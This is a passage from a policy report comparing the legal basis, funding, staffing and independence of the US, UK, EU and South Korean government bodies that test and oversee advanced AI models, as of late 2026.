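By mid-September, none of the bills from the Great American AI Act had reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. The roundup and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) both report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

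By the start of December 2026, no bill to establish the centre had become law. The centre's last full-year appropriation was $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the current stopgap law expires on 11 December.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. The unanimous committee vote in June suggests that a bill on the centre alone could attract those votes. By the end of November, a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, with co-chairs from both parties, had more than two dozen members.

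Public concern may help the centre, though it is hard to interpret. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity and land, which are outside the centre's remit.

Some of the people most worried about AI want a different agency. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from its risks. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, wants an independent AI safety agency. A stronger agency could therefore replace the centre, much as the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four narcotics agencies. Senator Mark Warner would instead build on what already exists by having NIST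 lead the testing of models.

### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute that November, and it became part of the science and technology department. Labour won the July 2024 election and soon shelved £1.3 billion of the Conservatives' computing projects, but kept the institute.

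On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. This is largely fair, since its tests already covered weapons and cyberattacks. The renaming therefore probably changed its work less than CAISI's did.

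The British government says the institute's budget is £66 million a year. ABC News describes the budget of the American centre, CAISI, as about one-eighth of the British one, counting only CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Transformer counts CAISI's $15 million total and says the British institute has almost six times the money. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, including over 100 technical specialists in 2025.

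The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law that would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. No such law has followed, and the institute still depends on companies to give it access to their models.

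The UK AI Security Institute's influence comes from its connections in government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Close ties with intelligence agencies might make the institute more cautious about what it publishes, but so far it has continued to publish research and test results, including a December 2025 report on trends in the abilities of frontier models.

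The institute has survived one change of governing party and several changes of minister, which shows that ministers in both main parties have found it useful. No minister has yet wanted less of its work, so its record does not show how well it would withstand one who did.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers behind it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, which came into force that August, gave the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. From 2 August 2026 the act lets the Commission demand documents from developers, test their models and fine the developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

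The act requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office, but it preserves the Commission's freedom to organise itself. The law therefore protects the function more firmly than the office. A future Commission that disliked the rules could move or shrink the office without new legislation, but it would need the agreement of the European Parliament and of the member states' governments in the Council to repeal the rules.

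The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on the safety of advanced models. It also promotes European AI and helps companies and public bodies adopt it. The US Atomic Energy Commission's similar duties to regulate and promote an industry conflicted, and the office's could too if the European Commission comes to see its own rules as an obstacle to European companies. The act's powers are so new that there is little evidence yet of how the office will use them.

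### South Korea

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, under the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol. A month later the opposition-controlled National Assembly passed a general law on AI with support from both main parties. The law, which took effect in January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute but does not require one.

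By then the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon, in April 2025, over his declaration of martial law, and Lee Jae-myung, a liberal, had won the election that June. Lee's government kept the institute and carried on with the law. Since both parties had already voted for the law, it is hard to say how much it protected the institute. A minister who wanted to close the institute could read the word "may" as permission to do so.

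The four bodies differ most in who holds the legal power over AI companies and in how freely the testers can publish:

| | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office | South Korean institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision; no statute by December 2026 | Ministerial decision; no statute | Commission decision, with powers under the 2024 AI Act | Government decision in 2024; a law in force since 2026 permits it |
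| Money and staff | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026, about $15 million with a loan; less than a third of UK AISI's staff | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 staff in 2025 | About 30 staff planned at the start |
| Function | Voluntary tests of models, assessment of foreign models, standards | Voluntary tests of models, research, advice to government | Enforcement of rules for general-purpose models, promotion of AI | Research, evaluation, support for policy |
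| Independence | Reports on models stopped in June 2026; staff report informally to the White House | Publishes, but ministers control it and companies control access | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI | Inside a state-funded research institute; the ministry sets its role |
| Change of name | 2025 and 2026 | 2025 | None; the act uses the name | None by the end of 2025 |
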